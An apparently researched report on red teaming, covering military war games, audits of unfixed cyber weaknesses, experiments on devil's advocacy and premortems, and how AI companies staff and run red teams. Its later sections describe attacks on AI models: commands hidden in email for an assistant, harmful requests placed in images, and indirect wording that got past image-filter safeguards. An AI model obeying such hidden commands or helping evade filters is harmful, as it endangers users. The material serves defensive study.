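Counting only the ignored warnings that came before defeats can make red teams look better at spotting bad plans than they are. Suppose red teams warn against 100 operations, commanders launch them all anyway, and 20 fail. If 20% of the operations that red teams don't warn against also fail, the red teams cannot tell a bad plan from a good one. A historian who looks for ignored warnings before defeats will still find 20, and will probably conclude that commanders should listen to red teams.

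Hindsight also makes red teams hard to judge. The Defense Science Board listed the Japanese planning for Pearl Harbor among its examples of unsuccessful red teaming, partly because the planners aimed at warships and left the oil tanks, dry docks and workshops alone. The Board may be right that a thorough red team might have caught this, but it was writing six decades later and knew which ships and facilities the Americans had needed in 1942. A red team in 1941 would have had to notice that the plan spared the oil tanks, and pick that out from many other possible objections.

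Nobody knows what would have happened at Midway if the Japanese admiral had respected the umpires' rulings in the war game. A better plan might have saved the Japanese carriers. But the Americans had broken Japanese codes and knew roughly where to wait, so they might have sunk the carriers anyway.

One of the Board's lesser-known examples comes closer to a proper test. In June and July 1945, the British flew full-scale mock raids against a German air-defence command they had captured intact in Denmark, to find out how well their electronic countermeasures had worked during the war. They could test the countermeasures against the enemy's actual equipment instead of their own idea of it. But no German fighters flew, most of the operators were inexperienced, and the war in Europe had ended.

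Auditors have an advantage over historians in tracing what became of red teams' findings, because they can start from a list of weaknesses already reported and check what happened to each.

### Known weaknesses that stayed open

For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, read reports of security tests carried out from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. In nearly every major programme they examined, testers had found weaknesses that could have stopped a mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

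Some programmes left weaknesses uncorrected after assessments had identified them. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and used the old weaknesses to take control of the system. The programme's officials do not seem to have rejected the earlier findings. They told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that nobody had put it in place, which they attributed to contractor error. In another programme, testers got in through 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

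The figure of 1 in 20 applies to one programme, and GAO probably quoted it because it was so bad. GAO also looked at systems still in development, so some programmes may have fixed the vulnerabilities before the weapons entered service.

Some programme officials also disbelieved the findings, calling the tests unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy has more time and money. One team had only 41 hours with its system, whereas a determined adversary could spend months or years on it. The testers have the better argument, since inside information made up for the months of work that a real attacker could put in. Their argument would be weaker if they had relied on a secret that an attacker could never uncover, even with unlimited time.

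Some delays are easier to justify. Officials in one programme were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but fully testing an update could take months. A faulty update to an aircraft, unlike one to an email system, could kill the crew. Some weapons can receive new software only when they return to certain places. A weapon may therefore stay in service for a long time with a known weakness, even when everyone involved wants to fix it.

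While GAO looked at weapons programmes, the Defense Department's inspector general looked at what the rest of the department did with its red teams' findings. Its first audit, in December 2012, found that cyber red teams did not report their results effectively and that the organisations they attacked did not effectively fix or track the weaknesses. All concerned agreed to improve. A little over seven years later, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that organisations still did not consistently fix the weaknesses red teams had found, or even list the unfixed ones in a plan.

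The department removed the counts from the public summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed most of the weaknesses or very few. A figure remains for one headquarters, US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Central and South America. It sent the auditors evidence of work on 19 of 41 weaknesses.

DoD OIG gave several causes for these failures. Organisations had not worked out how a weakness would affect their mission, had not set priorities for spending on fixes, or had not passed the red team's report to the people who would have to act on it. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure they did these things. DoD OIG did not list disagreement with the red teams as a cause, and most of the failures in this audit seem to have been administrative, unlike at Midway, where an admiral refused to accept an unwelcome result.

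The Defense Science Board had already said in 2003 that red teaming could succeed only if its findings led to timely action. The auditors wanted the Secretary of Defense to put one organisation in charge of following up red-team reports and to work out how many red teams the department needed. The department had 10 accredited teams in September 2019, and they could not meet the demand.

### The position in 2026

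The department has done some of this. *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024) reported that its chief information officer had issued a document setting up a department-wide cyber assessment programme. By mid-2026 DoD OIG listed only four of its 14 recommendations from 2020 as open, and the recommendation to put an organisation in charge of follow-up was no longer among them. Three of the four concerned the number, training and tools of the red teams. The fourth was that Southern Command deal with its unfixed weaknesses.

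In May 2026 the Department of Defense's inspector general, which now calls itself DoW OIG because the department has adopted "Department of War" as a secondary title, published *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force*. At the Air Force's request, an NSA team had examined 29 installations between July 2019 and September 2021 for weaknesses in the control systems that run services such as electricity, water and alarms. The audit does not describe this work as red-team attacks. But the NSA team gave the bases what a red team would have, a list of serious weaknesses found by outside experts, so the audit is fair evidence of what happens to such lists.

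Auditors visited five of the bases in 2025. The Air Force had fixed some of the weaknesses, partly fixed others, planned fixes for others and done nothing about the rest. The department again blacked out the numbers. Because of vacancies, turnover or inexperienced staff, all five bases lacked people with the skills to make the repairs, and they depended on contractors.

Some weaknesses were in equipment that the Air Force's civil engineers did not own. The engineers filed these under "other", assuming that the NSA had examined the equipment by mistake. In most cases they did not tell the owners until the auditors raised the matter, years after the assessments. One of these weaknesses concerned airfield security. The engineers considered it the responsibility of the base's security squadron but could not show that they had followed it up with the squadron, and it was still not fixed in August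 2025.

At one base, the official responsible for system security had reported more fixes than the auditors could find. The auditors concluded that somebody should check all of the official's other reported fixes too. This is a good argument for retests, because without one a false report of a repair looks the same as a true one. A false report may also be worse than an admission that nothing was fixed, because people stop looking for the problem.

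The department's general record looks better, at least when measured by closed recommendations. DoW OIG (2026) reviewed 12 of its own audits since 2019, including the one on red teams, and found that it had closed 35 of their 41 recommendations about finding weaknesses and installing software updates. The OIG closes a recommendation when it has verified that an organisation did what it agreed to do, which may be to change a procedure rather than fix a particular weakness. Some of the six open recommendations come from the Air Force audit, which was then only weeks old.

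### Where findings did lead to improvement

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* provides the best evidence that red teams' findings led to improvements. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, pays for red teams to attack US commands during their major exercises. For fiscal year 2023, it reported that commands "almost always" did better at the next assessment. Several had become better at keeping red teams out and reacting quickly to them, and stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objective. Red teams that got past the outer defences still generally succeeded.

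An office that reports on its own programme has an interest in good news, and the detailed assessments are secret. The commands also had other reasons to improve, including new security designs that the whole department was adopting. Still, the claim can be consistent with the audits, because a command that expects the same office to send another red team has a strong reason to fix the weaknesses the last one found. The Air Force bases faced no comparable second visit until the auditors came.

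Weapons programmes show a weaker sign of progress. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the test office, DOT&E, rated 6 of 12 systems (50%) as able to survive the threats they would face in combat, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. But if the underlying rate were still 30%, six or more successes in a group of 12 would happen by chance about one year in eight, and the 12 systems may have been easier to protect. DOT&E judged four of the other six not survivable and two partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. It also noted that some networks had been off limits to its testers.

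By 2023 the department's red teams had lost many of their experienced members, leaving fewer experienced people to carry out repeated attacks. DOT&E expected recovery to take many years. Testers may also have less time. GAO warned in June 2026 that the push to field new weapons quickly could outpace the test office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

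The people who make the repairs are short of time as well. DoW OIG warned that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours rather than weeks, and that AI models which find weaknesses and write the attacks will make this worse. The usual military process is much slower. Randy Resnick, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, told a conference in 2025 that programmes which attack first and fix afterwards often take nine months or more to reach the fix, according to *TechNet Cyber 2025 What You Missed* (2025), notes on the event by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

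For one set of security tests, Resnick's colleagues instead used "purple teams", in which red and blue work together and blue fixes each weakness while the attack is still going on. This removes most of the steps at which the audits found that weaknesses got lost, because the people who can make the repair are already taking part and nobody has to forward a report to the right office. Red loses some independence, which hardly matters if the problem is a weak password but would matter more if red had concluded that blue should never have connected the system to a network.

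## Experiments on assigned disagreement

Auditors can trace what became of a red team's findings, but they cannot see what the organisation would have done without the red team. Experiments get closer to that comparison by giving many people or groups the same problem, randomly assigning some to use a technique, and comparing the results. Most of these experiments test ways of challenging a plan in discussion, such as devil's advocacy and the premortem, rather than attacks on working systems.

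A technique may get people to list more objections, or make them less sure of a plan, without improving the decision. Promoters of these techniques sometimes cite the longer list or the lower confidence as if it showed that the decision was better.

### Devil's advocates and rival plans

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to reach a decision on a company case. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members drew up a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the others criticised it until everyone could accept a revised version. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated both. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

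Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, the two methods that required argument, both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. These differences matter more to a red team that needs the same engineers' help next month than to students whose group is about to disband.

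Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups that argued produced significantly better work than the average of their own members, whereas consensus groups did not. This may be because a friendly discussion does not always bring out important information that only one member has.

It is still unclear which kind of argument is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the opposite of the earlier result, though the groups using it took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry left players better placed for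 the long term than either alternative. Players also liked it best, contrary to the earlier experiments.

The dispute was already old by then, and Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, had pooled the existing studies to try to resolve it. Schwenk's second meta-analysis, published in 1990, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a single recommendation and nobody argues against it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarised more than 20 years of research as showing that both techniques outperform the expert approach. This is probably the safest conclusion, but the expert approach is a weak comparison, since few companies launch a product on one expert's recommendation alone. "Better" in these experiments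 also usually means that judges preferred a written plan or that a team did well in a game.

### When the dissenter means it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether it matters if a dissenter believes the argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read comments attributed to the other members of her group, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two members agreed with her that the sum should be low. A third, person B, also agreed in some groups but argued for a high sum in others. The experimenters told some participants that B really favoured a high sum and others that they had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference had to come from whether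 participants thought B believed them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) noted in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate in an earlier comparison of this type had mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Groups were told that the devil's advocate's own opinion matched the assigned position, were told that it contradicted it, or were not told what it was. A real dissenter led to better results than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

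The devil's advocate who already held the assigned opinion is the most relevant to red teams. The group knew this person was sincere, but the advocate still had less effect than someone who had objected without being asked. Red team members may believe their whole report and still have less influence for the same reason, because everyone knows that objecting is their job. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree.

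Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, and in others they disagreed from the start. The researchers told some groups of each kind to use devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this. The experiment had only 67 groups across four conditions, but its participants make such decisions in their jobs.

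These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because devil's advocacy can be better than easy agreement and still worse than real disagreement. A manager who wants a good argument about a launch should therefore first look for somebody who already thinks the launch is a mistake, and appoint a devil's advocate only if there is no such person. However, a sincere opponent may have more to lose by speaking up than a colleague assigned to object. Participants in Nemeth's experiments did not face this risk, since none of them had to go on working for the majority.

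In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had groups make decisions with advice from one AI system while a language model played devil's advocate, arguing against either the advice or the majority's opinion. The version that argued against the advice showed some promise in helping groups judge when to follow it. A language model can disagree without risking a career, and today's models argue far better than those of 2024. But everyone in the group knows the model was told to disagree, the same handicap that Nemeth's devil's advocates had.

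### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If a team lists 13 ways for a relief convoy to fail instead of ten, the extra three may include the dirty water tank or may be three versions of bad weather. Promoters of the premortem often cite a 30% improvement, and Gary Klein, who devised the method, wrote in 2007 that the study had found a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not show this.

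Experimenters have more often measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students, in five conditions, assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

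Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to an email about a security breach at their university. Those who imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem) lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 43 students, detected no difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers conclude in their poster that the premortem led to better ideas, but the results they report are ratings of how confident people were and how well they understood the plan.

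Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. People are often too confident in their plans, and a leader who has just lost some confidence may be more willing to pay for a test. But a premortem would presumably reduce confidence in a good plan too. In Veinott's experiment, the students' confidence may have recovered because they had fixed the plan or just because they had written something under the heading "solutions".

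*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports a much larger set of tests. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. Some of that blame was fair, since luck decides many basketball games. In a product team, though, the same habit could lead people to list careless customers and brilliant hackers as causes of failure and overlook flaws in the design.

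Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's 2016 experiment is better evidence on quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario was based on a historical case, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that had surprised the people involved in it. The experiment needs repeating because it had only about 20 teams and one scenario, but its participants, task and measure all resemble those of a design review.

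It is less clear that teams act on what they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, who held premortems early in a year-long project to make a game. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, yet few teams later simplified their design. They had found the problem themselves, so they could hardly dismiss it as an outsider's misunderstanding, but cutting levels would have meant giving up part of the game they wanted to make.

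Some evidence for premortems comes from long use. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them a much better way of drawing out risks. The reviewers were practitioners recommending a method they already used, and premortems were not randomly assigned to projects.

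### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. An analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent, and removes evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and chooses the one with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed ACH to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory.

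The scoring rule can give odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which an explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although the winner has almost nothing in its favour.

They tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half used ACH after a half-day's training, and the rest used whatever approach they liked. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written working, so the two papers report a single trial.

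The analysts had to decide which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30%, Dengo 45%) and had 12 clues, such as his languages and whether he had a job, with the percentage of each tribe that each clue fitted. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the right answer:

P(tribe | clues) ∝ tribe's share of the population × P(clue 1 | tribe) × … × P(clue 12 | tribe)

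This gives Conda 46%, Dengo 31%, Bango 15% and Acanda 8%.

| Result | Used ACH | Chose their own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the tribes' shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
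| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 that could be checked |

ACH made analysts much better at telling useful clues from useless ones, but their answers did not improve. Answering with random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, but its plausible range ran from about 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it, so any benefit on this task was probably small.

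The task put ACH at a disadvantage because the method has no step for background rates, in this case the tribes' shares, and nearly everyone who used it ignored them. An analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the shares would pick Acanda, at 36%, over Conda, at 33%. This omission would do no harm if the explanations started out equally likely. Only five of the 25 analysts followed the instruction to count only the evidence against each tribe, so the trial also tested ACH as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH would probably do even worse on real intelligence problems because they are messier. That is plausible but untested, and a table might help more when someone has to keep track of hundreds of reports instead of 12 clues on a page.

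Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than the technique. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Also averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out noise, since random numbers improved by a similar amount when averaged. Still, averaging the estimates of two or three people produced most of the gain, and any review team could do that.

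Earlier trials of ACH were smaller. In one with 24 participants, ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, according to Dhami and colleagues. Agencies nevertheless adopted such techniques widely after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND review, found that none of the agencies contacted routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques helped. The few relevant studies were old and had mixed results. A US military intelligence college published two experiments in 2000, and structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one but had little effect in the other.

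Artner and colleagues at RAND also read 63 intelligence reports and found signs of structured techniques in 18. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. One was built around a key assumptions check, which the researchers thought had made it more useful to specialists. But they did not test whether the forecasts came true, and analysts may have chosen these techniques for topics that already called for several scenarios.

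### From paper problems to products

Several of these experiments used people with relevant jobs, so the usual objection to laboratory research, that students are not managers, applies only to some of them. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), for example, studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. A bigger difference between the experiments and real workplace decisions is that participants had little at stake. In the torpedo experiment, nobody had spent two years on the fuse or had a bonus that depended on getting it into service by December.

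Higher stakes probably make people slower to accept a finding. The game developers were working on a real project, though probably with less money at risk than a robot manufacturer, and even they mostly kept the complexity they had identified as a danger. These experiments give some reason to think that premortems raise the chance of finding a problem, but much less reason to think that anyone will accept a fix that delays a launch.

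Laboratory experiments may also underrate these techniques because all the participants have the same few pages of information, whereas someone on a real project often knows something awkward that they haven't told the others. Collins retells Klein's story of a military project to write planning software. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the programs would not run properly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. An experiment with students and a fictional plan cannot reproduce this kind of disclosure, which may be the main benefit of holding a premortem in a company.

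Nemeth's results probably matter less when a red team can demonstrate a flaw. If its members show colleagues a video of a home robot unlocking the front door for a stranger, it hardly matters whether their criticism is sincere. But people will still have to argue about whether the flaw is serious enough to delay the release, and an assigned critic is at a disadvantage in that argument.

A company that develops many products could test some of this by choosing at random which projects hold a premortem and comparing the faults that customers report after release. It would need many projects, because serious faults are rare, but it could see much sooner whether the premortems had changed any designs.

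## How AI companies staff and run red teams

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. The team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that caused errors in older kinds of AI model, and its workload grew greatly after chatbots arrived. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has recruited outside testers for its major launches since 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how. Both companies are describing their own testing, so their papers, like the military practitioners' accounts, are better evidence of procedure than of results.

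### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads and summarises people's email, an example used by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The red-team engagement below is hypothetical and combines Microsoft's and OpenAI's methods.

Microsoft's team scopes a test by first asking what harm could come to somebody in the real world, then working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. With the email assistant, a user might click on a malicious link because the assistant's summary recommended it. This approach also helps the team decide what to skip or test less. A small model that can't read coded messages doesn't need testing with them, and a model that helps write stories needs less scrutiny than the same model summarising patients' records.

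The next step is the threat model. Microsoft's version lists the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor here is a scammer who can email the victim but has no direct access to the assistant. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the text they are processing, so the assistant may follow a command hidden in a message. Microsoft's testers also treat ordinary users as actors, playing people who run into a failure by accident, such as someone whose summary leaves out the line cancelling a meeting.

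OpenAI employees choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results. Outside testers then narrow or widen the list. The red team for the email assistant would need a security specialist and probably someone who knows how fraudsters write.

The company must also decide which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues describe four stages, from an early model without safeguards to the finished product after release. Testers can learn what the technology can do from the early model, but their findings may be obsolete by launch. If they test the released product, they see exactly what customers get, but customers are already exposed to any flaws they find. Testers of the email assistant need something close to the finished product, because the attack depends on how mail reaches the model.

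Testers looking for new kinds of harm get open-ended instructions, while those checking for known harms get a list. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically elaborate ones, which usually require full access to the model. In one Microsoft operation, a model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied with those contained in a picture. Microsoft's team also uses software that generates and sends attacks automatically, because there are now too many products to test entirely by hand.

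For each finding, an OpenAI tester typically records the input, the output and the category of harm, rates the severity, and explains the rating. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and hands its findings to the product team, which has the staff and budget to fix them. For example, engineers might stop an assistant from displaying links sent by strangers. This makes the product safer, although the model is still as easy to trick as before.

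Then somebody has to check the fix. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, free software that turns red-team findings into tests that developers can rerun, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026). The hidden command could become a test that runs on every new version of the assistant, which should catch the old weakness if it comes back. A scammer who words the command differently might still get through, so a proper retest also needs someone trying to defeat the fix.

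OpenAI has published at least one case in which it acted on testers' findings before release. Testers of its image generator DALL-E used indirect descriptions to get sexual content past the filters, and the company then strengthened the filters. But neither company's account gives the share of findings that led to a fix.

### Who does the testing

| Testers | Usual access | What they add | Main drawback |
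|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Products before release, with inside knowledge | They know how the system works | They may not be free to refuse a job or speak publicly |
| Invited experts | Often unreleased versions, sometimes without safeguards | Knowledge of medicine, law, a language or a region | The company chooses them and usually binds them to secrecy |
| Paid crowdworkers | A chat window and limited time | Many attempts at low cost | Payment by the task rewards shortcuts |
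| The public | A chat window or the product on sale | Varied experience | People go for easy attacks |
| Government agencies | Whatever the company agrees to | Shared methods and knowledge of national security | They depend on the company's cooperation |

Several of Microsoft's eight lessons explain why it keeps a permanent team of its own. Testers must understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Attackers don't need advanced mathematics. Red teaming differs from running a benchmark. Automation extends its coverage, but human judgment remains crucial. Harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure. Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones, and the work of testing them never ends.

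The lesson about benchmarks is the most useful of these, because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. To explore a newer harm, the team got a language model to adopt the goal of defrauding people, then connected it to speech software to make an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The test showed that such a scammer could be built, but didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

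Companies also use outside testers, because employees can't know everything. OpenAI's outside testers found that its GPT-4o model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which the company had not intended. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that for the earlier GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from the teams that police abuse on online platforms. It also notes that companies sometimes offer such experts prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money.

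Crowdworkers cost less than experts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired several hundred who had no special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". They produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. Some workers reused one insulting request, changing a word or two each time. They earned more this way, but the researchers learned little from these attacks.

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI let more than 2,000 people test language models from eight major developers. The participants, who included security professionals, novices and children, competed for points in 21 challenges covering failures such as bias and false statements. The organisers published a dataset of conversations in which the models had produced harmful content, and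 in 2024 Humane Intelligence used it in a programme that paid people for finding bias.

The dataset shows what people could get the models to do, but not what the eight developers did about it. The format also influenced the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that crowds with limited time usually choose attacks that succeed easily, so harder ones may go untested.

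Microsoft pays researchers for each serious weakness they find through its Zero Day Quest contest. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* reports that the latest edition offers up to $5 million and that the previous one paid out $1.6 million. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest returns* (2025) calls the contest the largest public hacking event ever, although only invited researchers could attend the live part in spring 2026. Contests like this test products already on sale, so they add to pre-release review but can't replace it.

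In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft conceded that no internal team can have all the specialist knowledge, languages and regional understanding that testing now requires. Through the alliance, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is assembling a network of specialists to join its own operations.

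The gifts are small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did a group at New York University (NYU, 2026). If all 18 laboratories got the same, the total was $450,000. The gifts have no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they need not test a Microsoft product. The specialist network could matter more for products, though Microsoft has not said how many people will join or on what terms.

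The US and UK governments also take part. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements the company signed in May 2026 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The American agreement covers joint work on methods, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, but gives the US agency no power over a release. The joint work could make results easier to compare between companies.

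### What testers told researchers

The fullest outside study of this work is *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit partner in the DEF CON event. They interviewed 26 people, nearly all between August and December 2023, and observed DEF CON and two other public events. At one, in January 2024, election officials, journalists and other experts tested five models' answers to questions about elections. The other, a month later in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined testing with practical uses such as planning a business.

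Nine of the 26 participants worked in industry, and two more had experience of both industry and government. The rest included academics, contracted testers, people from government and a non-profit, and three community college students who had taken part at DEF CON. The researchers started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others, so the sample can show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is. Most names below are pseudonyms.

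The interviewees disagreed about what red teaming is. Will Pearce, a security specialist who agreed to be named, thought much AI red teaming was a search for ordinary faults that developers should have caught. He thought red teams should look for problems nobody had considered. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety at a company, saw red teaming as a substitute for good evaluation methods that did not exist yet. Emily, who had a similar job, looked for outputs that would make a person say "this shouldn't have happened". Sam tested content for a company and disliked calling it red teaming, because the name implied that customers were the enemy. Asma, a human rights consultant, used red teaming to gather evidence about effects on freedom of expression.

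Some students had other aims. One, who had grown up in a small town in India, asked a model about the town and got a vague, general answer. An engineer in California would probably never have thought of that test. Another student, Zuri, liked the idea of giving communities some power over AI but worried that the companies were really there to harvest data. Many participants mainly wanted to learn how the models worked, which they could do even if nobody found anything new. So if a company says only that outsiders have red-teamed its model, readers learn very little.

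The interviewees' accounts of what happened afterwards were more alike. David, an academic who had taken part in a company's exercise, heard that his prompts might help update its safety filters. He also had the impression that the company might change its content policy, but he never learned whether it had done either. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants reported.

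Some of the delay had technical causes. Paras, who worked on responsible AI at a company, said that one strange output is not enough to make a policy. Colleagues have to find more examples, decide whether they form a pattern, and agree on a label, a process he called "excruciatingly long and drawn-out". Peter, an auditor, thought that findings might influence fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a finished model with a little extra training, but would not justify spending millions to retrain a large model. Jasmine could change a model's training data but had no control over what customers did with it. In her view, the people who know how to reduce harm work far from those with the power to do it.

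The study does not show that companies wasted the consultants' findings, because a company may fix a flaw without telling the consultant who found it. But a tester who hears nothing back can't check the repair or learn which kinds of report persuade engineers. The interviews are old by the standards of this industry and predate tools such as RAMPART.

### How AI practice compares with military practice

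AI companies probably do best on access. The Defense Science Board wanted sponsors to deliberately vary what a red team knows, and OpenAI's four stages do this. Experts sometimes get models without safeguards and can look for deep flaws, while members of the public see roughly what an ordinary attacker would.

Red teamers are less independent, because an employee may be unable to turn down an assignment and the company picks its own outside experts. Outsiders do reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest to some extent, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but an expert who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to please the company. Philip, one of the academics in the Data & Society study, suggested paying testers from public and charitable funds. Microsoft's gifts to universities avoid some of the problem, though the money still comes from the company.

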